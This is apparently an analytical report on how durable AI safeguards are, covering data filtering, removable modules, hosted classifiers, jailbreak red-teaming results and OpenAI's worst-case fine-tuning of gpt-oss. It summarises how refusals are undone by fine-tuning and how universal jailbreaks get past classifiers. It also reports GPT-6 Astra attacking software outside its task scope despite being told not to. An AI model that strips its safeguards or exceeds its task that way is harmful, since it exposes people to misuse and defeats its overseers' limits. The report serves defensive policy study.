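The developer may also get little credit for trying to build durable safeguards, because customers, insurers and regulators can reward them only if they can tell which safeguards are durable. Outsiders can test published weights, but a failed attack shows only that that attack did not work. A thorough search also takes a lot of computing. The *TamperBench* protocol implies about 7,500 trial runs, with 21 models, nine attacks and 40 settings for each pair, and researchers would have to repeat the search whenever someone invented a better attack.

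Few developers seem to publish such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public evidence in 2025 that companies releasing open-weight models had rigorously tested what those models could do with their safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tests may encourage developers to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards. PATCHER's results suggest how this could happen without dishonesty. A developer that knew which data a test would use could train its model to resist fine-tuning on similar data and score well, even though the model remained vulnerable to other data.

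The quality of the test could determine which safeguard a developer builds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing the test is worth 10 to the developer because it satisfies a regulator or a large customer. A superficial safeguard costs 1 and a durable one costs 6.

| | Chance of passing a short, fixed test | Developer's average gain | Chance of passing a wide search of attacks | Developer's average gain |
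|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial safeguard | 90% | 8 | 10% | 0 |
| Durable safeguard | 95% | 3.5 | 70% | 1 |

With the short test, the developer does better by building the superficial safeguard, even if its engineers know how to build the durable one. With the wide search, it does better by building the durable safeguard, but only because that safeguard has a good chance of passing. If that chance were 50%, the developer would lose 1 on average by building it, and would do better to skip the test or keep the weights private. The 2026 results are closer to the 50% case, since none of the defences in *TamperBench* withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model as useful as before.

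## Safeguards built in before release: filtered data and partly closed weights

An attacker who undoes refusal training only changes how a model uses knowledge it already has, whereas after data filtering the attacker has to teach the model the missing subject. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models gain most of their core knowledge in pretraining, which suggests that a safeguard applied then could change the model more deeply than one added later.

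### Training models without hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages. For the first, they used an AI model to pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A program then accepted any training document that contained fewer than two of these terms. About 92% of pretraining documents passed this check.

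In the second stage, a small AI classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples judges whether each remaining document is really about the hazardous subject. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model itself, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors.

For the main part of pretraining, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier only in a weaker filter for a short final stage of training on higher-quality text. They deliberately removed too much because a few missed documents might teach the model what they wanted to keep out. The classifier also flags many harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of those it flags are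 hazardous.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some text more than once to reach that total.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as modifying viruses. Someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46% on the standard set of questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other AI models could not answer from the options alone. In a second test, which had 1,076 questions, they showed the model one answer at a time and compared the probabilities it gave to each.

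On the first test, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. On the second, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. The team found no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The methods differed more under attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but not filtering.

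The team also tried training models on false information about biological threats. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### How much fine-tuning undoes a filter

O'Brien and colleagues describe their result as resistance to 10,000 training steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the same figure as the amount of training that reverses the safeguard. They estimate that this training would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data.

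Finding the data may be much harder. The hazardous documents came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues think truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody knows how good the data must be for an attack to work.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a field where the data is easy to get, training models on protein sequences but leaving out those from viruses. Filtering made the largest model clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely changed its performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost ability for at most about $80. The cost rose with the size of the model, so filtering might be a greater obstacle in much larger ones.

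Later experiments on text were also less favourable. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering on medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, undoing a document filter took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method. Removing only the medical words and phrases within documents raised the figure to 13 times.

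Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a step to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they ran one that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had removed. This multiplied the fine-tuning needed by 20 in their largest model. The table compares their results with those of Shilov and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues.

| Model and missing subject | Safeguard | Fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model |
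|---|---|---|
| 254 million weights, biology (Shilov and colleagues) | Unlearning after pretraining | 13 million tokens |
| | Filtering | 85–92 million tokens |
| 1.03 billion weights, medicine (Glarou and Jaggi) | Filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| | Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| | Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |
| 3 billion weights, viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | Filtering | Up to about 1.4 billion tokens |

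The figures for filtering vary widely partly because the teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how soon a filtered model could match an unfiltered model trained on educational web pages at predicting medical research papers. Fine-tuning on such papers also teaches their style and format, so a model might catch up on this measure before it has learned much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues used factual questions, which are harder to answer from style alone. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that filtering is always ten times as durable as methods applied later.

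Filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that their largest model with word-level filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps widened as the models grew. But the largest text model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open models have, and no one has published a comparable test on a model the size of the leading ones.

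### Knowledge, behaviour and skill

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each preceded by a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models answered them well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model. That is less reassuring if the model can explain a document the person would not understand.

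Filtering is also a poor way to prevent harmful behaviour. Other researchers found that models pretrained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from ordinary text how to insult someone or agree to a harmful request, because neither needs precise knowledge. The model may also need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid. By contrast, the details of how to alter a virus appear in relatively few documents.

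Hacking ability is hard to filter out of a model's training data because software engineers need much of the same knowledge, and that knowledge is spread across a large share of the code on the internet. A developer could remove papers on attack methods, but removing enough code to make the model bad at hacking would probably make it bad at programming too. Few companies would accept that, because writing code is one of the main things their customers pay for.

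Even for scientific knowledge, it is difficult to choose what to remove. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but notes that researchers have not established which training content produces which abilities. Filters can also weaken a model's knowledge of related subjects. Rathi and Radford wanted to keep their model's knowledge of biology, but their word-level filter slightly reduced it.

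A filtered model may still need to refuse questions, since a confident wrong answer about medicine can do harm. Rathi and Radford found that how well a model learned to refuse depended on how its training data was filtered. After refusal training, the model whose data had medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model whose data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

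### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering the training data leaves the model with the same gaps in knowledge for every user. Several teams have tried to train a single model that stores hazardous knowledge in a separate part, so that the developer can delete that part for some users and keep it for others.

Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of a model's weights for biology. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, they updated only the reserved weights. When it trained on text labelled as safe, they switched those weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Deleting the reserved weights after training removed much of the model's knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, about the same as for a filtered model. The method slowed learning of other subjects by 6%.

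This approach can handle labelling mistakes better than filtering can. If a filter misses a biology document, the whole model learns from it. In Shilov and colleagues' method, a biology document with no clear label can update every weight, but in practice it mainly changes the reserved ones, which already specialise in biology.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects by giving one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. The four modules give 16 possible combinations from a single training run, while filtering would need a new run for each. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, deleting the virology module worked about as well as filtering out virology data. When half the training data had no labels, deleting the module worked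 better than filtering.

The attack in these tests used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover some of the knowledge. They also had not worked out how to turn such a model into a chatbot that follows instructions. They reported that, as of July 2026, Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not used the method in its production models.

Separating knowledge after pretraining appears to be harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a finished model. When the team used only a masking rule like Shilov and colleagues', the model still scored 68.4% on questions about hazardous subjects after they deleted those parts. Two further techniques reduced the hazardous knowledge that remained, but the result suggests that developers benefit from planning the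 separation before training starts.

### Keeping a small part closed

A developer could also publish most of a model's weights while protecting a small part that makes harmful fine-tuning fail. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a partially protected open-weight release.

Fine-tuning works by sending a correction signal backwards through the model, which shows how each weight should change. Huang and colleagues insert a layer that blocks this signal for harmful examples. If h is the row of numbers that represents a piece of text inside the model, the layer computes

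(hWhᵀ)h

where W is a fixed grid of numbers and hᵀ is h written as a column. Every term in the correction signal that passes back through this layer includes hW or hWᵀ. The developer chooses W so that both are close to zero for harmful text, and the signal then almost disappears. A second added part, the inverse adapter, reverses the layer's effect on the model's answers, so the model otherwise behaves as before.

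In six combinations of model and data, harmful fine-tuning barely increased the share of attacks that succeeded. The layer let most harmless examples through, although on one harder dataset, blocking harm conflicted more clearly with allowing useful training.

These results apply only to an attacker who does not delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part. The threat model also limits the attacker to one processor, about 100 harmful examples and ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Ruling out deletion matters most because the adapter cancels the layer's effect, so an attacker who removed both would recover the original, unprotected model.

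The safeguard therefore depends on making the protected part hard to remove. Huang and colleagues mention encrypting it and building it into the surrounding calculations, but they test neither method and do not claim to have a finished product. Such measures would also remove some of what users value in open weights. Researchers might be unable to inspect the part of the model most relevant to safety, and companies might find it harder to compress the model or run it with their own software.

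### Deciding before pretraining

A developer must choose what data to filter before pretraining, when it may not yet know whether it will publish the weights. If it expects only to host the model, it has less reason to filter the data, because it can filter the model's inputs and outputs instead. O'Brien and colleagues argue that data filtering is still useful to a host, since some attacks get past input and output filters. Data filtering would also limit what a thief could do with stolen weights. But a pharmaceutical company might pay for the knowledge that filtering removes.

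The developer can restore some of the knowledge it filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive documents and give only trusted customers access. This would take advantage of the model's ability to use information it is given, which is a weakness in a published model. The host could also fine-tune a second version on the removed documents. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a filtered model to add knowledge worked about as well as using separate modules.

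| Plan | Full pretraining runs | What hosted customers get | What people who download the weights get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filtered model | One | The filtered model, perhaps with a restricted database | The filtered model | Some paying customers lose useful knowledge |
| Separate filtered and unfiltered models | Two | The full model | The filtered model | Almost doubles the cost of pretraining |
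| Filtered model, with knowledge added later for hosting | One | Either version, depending on trust | The filtered model | The host must run two versions |
| Removable modules | One | Any combination of modules | The model with hazardous modules deleted | Researchers have tested it only on fairly small models |

Filtering is a weaker commitment than it first appears, because a developer can train the finished model on the documents it left out of pretraining. It already has this data, which an attacker would struggle to find. A developer that hosts its own model could do this without telling anyone. Leaving the filter out is harder to reverse, because a developer that later wanted a filtered model might have to repeat pretraining.

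Suppose, with invented numbers, that pretraining costs $100 million and filtering costs $1 million. Restoring the removed knowledge in a second version for hosted customers, and running that version, costs another $2 million. Publishing an unfiltered model would cause $100 million more harm than publishing a filtered one. Other safeguards prevent misuse of the hosted version.

| When the developer considers filtering | Cost of having a filtered model to publish | Share of harm it must bear before filtering pays |
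|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining, when it is certain to publish | $3 million | More than 3% |
| Before pretraining, with a 50% chance of publishing | $3 million | More than 6% |
| After pretraining on unfiltered data | $101 million | Filtering never pays |

In the last case, even a developer that bore all the harm would not pay for a second pretraining run. It would either publish the unfiltered model or keep it private. A rule or liability that took effect only when a company released its weights could therefore come too late to encourage filtering, unless the company expected it before pretraining began.

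## Tests of safeguards on hosted models

A developer that trained its model on unfiltered data can still limit misuse by keeping the weights private and adding system-level safeguards. An attacker who can only send requests has to find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help it would normally refuse. A hosted safeguard's durability therefore depends on how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak and how long the jailbreak works before the host blocks it. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind because a single one works on most harmful requests in a subject.

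### Layers and repairs

The filters around a hosted model are usually classifiers, smaller AI models that label text as allowed or forbidden. One classifier reads each request, and another checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. A host may also verify a customer's identity before opening an account or unlocking sensitive abilities. Other safeguards include refusal training, monitoring and account suspension.

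Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, call the use of several layers of safeguards defence in depth. If three layers each independently missed a tenth of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. Real layers are less independent than that. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks built to defeat each layer in turn got through several of them.

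A host that learns of a new jailbreak can usually block it without retraining the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. Engineers write rules about what to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what to forbid, such as recipes for mustard gas. An AI model uses the rules to generate thousands of example conversations, many disguised using known jailbreak techniques, and the engineers train classifiers on them. To fix a gap, they change the rules or examples and retrain the classifiers. They can also investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers.

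Outside testers find some of the gaps in safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes "rapid feedback loops" with American and British government evaluators, who continued to test one of the company's products after release.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers with 183 outside participants, who spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten, and nobody found one. However, the early version refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

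Anthropic then tested a lighter version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

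In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model for a week. The 339 people who got answers to at least one of the eight test questions together spent about 3,700 hours trying. The safeguards held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the result shows how long they lasted without repair.

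### A cheaper version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the company's later work in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found that the first system missed some attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless alone. They replaced its separate checks with one classifier that reads both together, which worked better but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they then screened conversations with a cheaper check and sent only the suspicious ones to the expensive classifier.

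In the final system, the cheap check is a probe, which reuses numbers that the main model has already calculated while writing its answer. For each token, the probe computes

σ(Wᵀψ + b)

where ψ is a list of the model's internal numbers, W and b are values that the engineers set by training, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. This takes very little arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. On real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second classifier.

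The table compares the four tested systems. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Attempts by testers | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
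| One classifier for both | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in protection. If the final system had been no better than the first, testers would have found 3.7 serious failures on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. This assumes that attempts are independent, which is generous because testers learn as they go. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through. No tester found a universal jailbreak in the final system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the paid programme found one in the third system either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort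 and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers add roughly 1% to computing and that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, or about 500 in every million requests. The 0.38% figure comes from the earlier sample of 5,000 conversations. On the closer comparison in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

Jailbreaks that get past classifiers can also make the model less capable. One kind cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Fine-tuning attacks on downloaded weights often reduce a model's abilities less, so a criminal may get more useful help from an altered open model than from a stronger hosted model that has been jailbroken.

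### How long experts need

Anthropic designed and ran these trials itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks the safeguards of several companies with their cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, but more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, which required a new attack.

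By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to find one. It counts an attack as successful when the model complies, whether or not a novice could use the answer.

In spring 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, according to The Decoder. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours. The shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour result, because companies usually defend biology more heavily than hacking. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times afterwards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so outsiders may not know whether a host's repairs have succeeded.

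Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, later attacks could take experts much less time.

Protection varies more between subjects and companies than the 40-fold improvement suggests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the leader of AISI's team of attackers, puts the time needed to break safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models do not generally resist attack better. In AISI's data, differences in ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort and money companies put into their defences.

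*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a July announcement from a research nonprofit, gives the clearest comparison between companies. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four hosted models. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
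|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard, and an expert who invents new attacks might still defeat the two models that passed. The two failures are harder to excuse, since competitors already block the same techniques. All four companies host their models and so have the same opportunity to build strong protection, but some have used it much more than others.

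### Fine-tuning on the host's machines

A host that sells fine-tuning gives up part of its advantage, because customers can use the service to weaken the model's safeguards. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and was enough to compromise the model's refusals (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The attack also worked on Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download.

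That experiment shows how fragile the refusals were, but it is a poor guide to a service that screens training data and checks the finished model's output. The host can also test the private version before the customer uses it, run classifiers on every answer, and revoke the model if it is abused.

Screening is probably the weakest of these controls. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code, gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A filter for text about weapons would have passed that training data. AISI warned in 2025 that fine-tuning services may add weaknesses that are hard to mitigate.

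Classifiers outside the model should hold up better, because fine-tuning the main model does not change them. Probes may not, since they depend on the model's internal numbers, which fine-tuning alters. A host that relied on a probe might have to recheck or retrain it for each customer's version, which would make Anthropic's cheapest safeguard more expensive to offer with fine-tuning.

Classifiers also cover only the subjects their developer chose. Anthropic trained the classifiers in these trials to recognise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They would not stop a bank's fine-tuned assistant from insulting customers, so a company that sells fine-tuning still has a reason to make its models' refusals withstand it.

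### Open weights on other companies' servers

Outside companies that host an open-weight model choose their own filters, which complicates tests of the model's safeguards. If a tester sends harmful requests through one host and gets refusals, the refusals may come from the model's weights or from the host's filter. To distinguish between the two, the tester would have to send the same requests to several hosts and to a private copy with no filters. Refusals from the private copy come from the weights. Any further refusals come from the hosts' filters, provided all the copies run with the same settings and instructions.

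The publisher could make safeguards easier for hosts to add by releasing a probe or classifier with the weights. A host that has the weights can read the model's internal activations as easily as the developer can, so running the probe would add almost nothing to its costs. But the host would still have to want to use it, and strict hosts may lose customers to laxer ones.

Such hosts also limit how long a closed developer's safeguards can hold back misuse. AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable models gives society time to prepare before similar abilities become cheap and widely available. In 2026 AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If people can run those open models without filters, society may have no more than those four to seven months to prepare.

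### Whether restricting weights misses the target

Gomes uses the 2023 experiment to argue that restricting open weights misses the main problem. If ten examples can undo a model's refusals through a paid service, people could still undo them that way after a ban on publishing weights. Gomes adds that restrictions can push people towards tools that nobody monitors, and can make countries that lack large data centres depend on foreign companies.

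The evidence for the second point is indirect. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had banned. Those workers were ignoring an employer's rules, often perhaps to reach an ordinary hosted service, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would do if developers stopped publishing weights. Gomes also points to the smuggling of restricted AI chips, which shows that determined buyers evade controls on hardware.

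Gomes is right that the price of training hardly distinguishes attacks on hosted models from attacks on downloaded weights. The hosted attack cost less than 20 cents, and attacks on downloaded weights often cost no more than tens of dollars. But a customer of a hosted service must have an account and hand over the training data, and the host can still filter later requests or delete the altered model. Someone who alters a downloaded model avoids all of this and can share the result.

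Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But AISI found that attacks on open-weight models took about as long as attacks on the less well defended hosted models. The advantage of hosting comes from monitoring and repairing the service, so a careless host may offer little more protection than an open-weight release.

Gomes would put controls into AI chips instead. Under one proposed rule, chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of computing. But Gomes stresses that removing refusals takes negligible computing, so the rule would probably miss the attack that motivates the argument. A second rule would tie the most capable models to registered machines, which would prevent unauthorised copying but also make open weights much less open. Older chips would remain outside both rules for years.

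### A substitute for durable weights

Cheap classifiers give a developer that hosts its model less reason to pay for lasting safeguards in the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of an unprotected hosted model would cost its developer $20 million a year, and that classifiers would prevent 95% of this loss. If the classifiers add 1% to a yearly computing bill of $200 million, the developer spends $2 million to save $19 million, and lasting safeguards in the weights could save at most the remaining $1 million. If the classifiers instead added 23.7%, as Anthropic's did in early 2025, they would cost $47.4 million, more than they would save, and the developer would not buy them for this purpose. Lasting safeguards in the weights could then save up to $20 million a year.

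The risk of theft makes lasting safeguards in a hosted model's weights somewhat more valuable. If thieves had a 1% chance each year of copying the model, and the developer would bear $100 million of the resulting harm, lasting safeguards would be worth up to another $1 million a year. A developer has a stronger reason to invest in them if it thinks theft is more likely or expects to publish the model later.

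Data filtering and classifiers both need little computing power, but filtering removes knowledge from the model for every customer. A host can switch off a classifier for an approved laboratory, or quickly correct it if it blocks too much.

AISI's tests of OpenAI's recent models show how much dangerous ability can remain beneath a hosted model's safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took over a simulated company network in every completed run. The newer model's median run cost $168. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

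In an earlier simulation, AISI switched off only the classifiers for hacking. GPT-6 Astra then completed attacks on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). No malicious customer had requested these attacks, but AISI noted that OpenAI had designed its standard safeguards to block such behaviour. Anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the hacking classifiers.

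These results show why a host's good score against jailbreaks reveals little about how durable its model's safeguards are. Two companies could do equally well in FAR.AI's test even if one model's refusals would survive long fine-tuning and the other's could be undone with ten examples. To tell them apart, a tester would have to fine-tune each model with the outer layers switched off, which only the host can allow. The results do not show that OpenAI neglected the weights, since removing hacking ability would probably also make a model worse at programming.

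## What developers test and disclose

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible, and then considered whether the result was too dangerous to release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. Few other developers have reported similar tests, though some may have run them without publishing the results.

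### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, data on dangerous subjects and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Most published tests of durability use far cheaper attacks.

The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it still did well on difficult science questions.

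The team then trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it worked and gave it questions from public and private collections. They also had o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, plant errors in laboratory instructions for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

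Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "High" level of ability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The team's tests mostly measured harmless skills that such work would require, so a score meant little on its own. The team therefore compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

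| Biology test | What the model must do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory instructions | Lower | Slightly higher than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
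| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in instructions that are not online | Lower | Clearly higher |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with web access.

The long-answer test shows why it matters which version a developer examines. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it outscored human experts, who scored about 20%. A developer that tested only the released version would have measured how well the model refused without finding out how well it could answer.

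Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute the poor results to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Removing the refusals made no difference, because the original model had never refused a hacking test.

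### How reliable the result is

The comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the danger from open models. The team did not fine-tune the three rival models or give them the same tools, so their scores may understate what an attacker could do with them.

Other limits may have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training data was fairly small and included no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. The team used simple tools to connect the model to a browser and a computer, though earlier research had found that more elaborate ones can improve results. The team also did not try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining.

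OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They received an early draft, unpublished details of the data and a one-hour question session. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. OpenAI wrote TroubleshootingBench partly in response, because ProtocolQA uses published instructions that a model may have seen in training.

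The card also lists the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined. One was to let the model make several attempts at each step of every test and keep the best. OpenAI replied that it had tried this in some tests and expected little more from it. The reviewers commented on the method, but OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either subject.

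### A release that did not depend on durable safeguards

Wallace and colleagues report that two findings contributed to the decision to publish: the fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3 overall, and other open models could already do nearly as much in biology. Both findings would hold even if every user immediately removed the refusals.

A developer can therefore limit the harm from open weights by publishing only models too weak to do much damage. This saves it the work of making safeguards durable, and is safer than relying on the tamper-resistant methods that other researchers have broken. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tamper-resistant training in OpenAI's documents on gpt-oss.

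This approach stops working once the models a company wants to publish become dangerous without safeguards. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and wrote that developers would then probably need new methods, such as ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning. AISI's network simulations with GPT-6 Astra suggest that models' hacking ability has since improved quickly.

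The comparison with other open models creates a different problem for incentives, because the risk a model adds can fall without any change to the model, as it did with gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better. Alibaba and Moonshot then released stronger models during the testing, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do.

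As an invented example, suppose a durable safeguard would prevent 20 units of harm if attackers had no other model to use. A developer that bore half the harm would pay up to 10 units for it. If attackers could do 90% of the same harm with a rival's unprotected model, the safeguard would prevent only 2 units, and the developer would pay no more than 1. Each release with weak safeguards therefore gives the next developer less reason to build strong ones. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering a model's total risk as well as its marginal risk.

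### What other developers report

In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reviewed what three large publishers of open-weight models had disclosed about safety testing. Meta stated that it had tested its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not give its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 included a short test in which the model rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography or privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1 or its other models. As far as the reviewers knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing.

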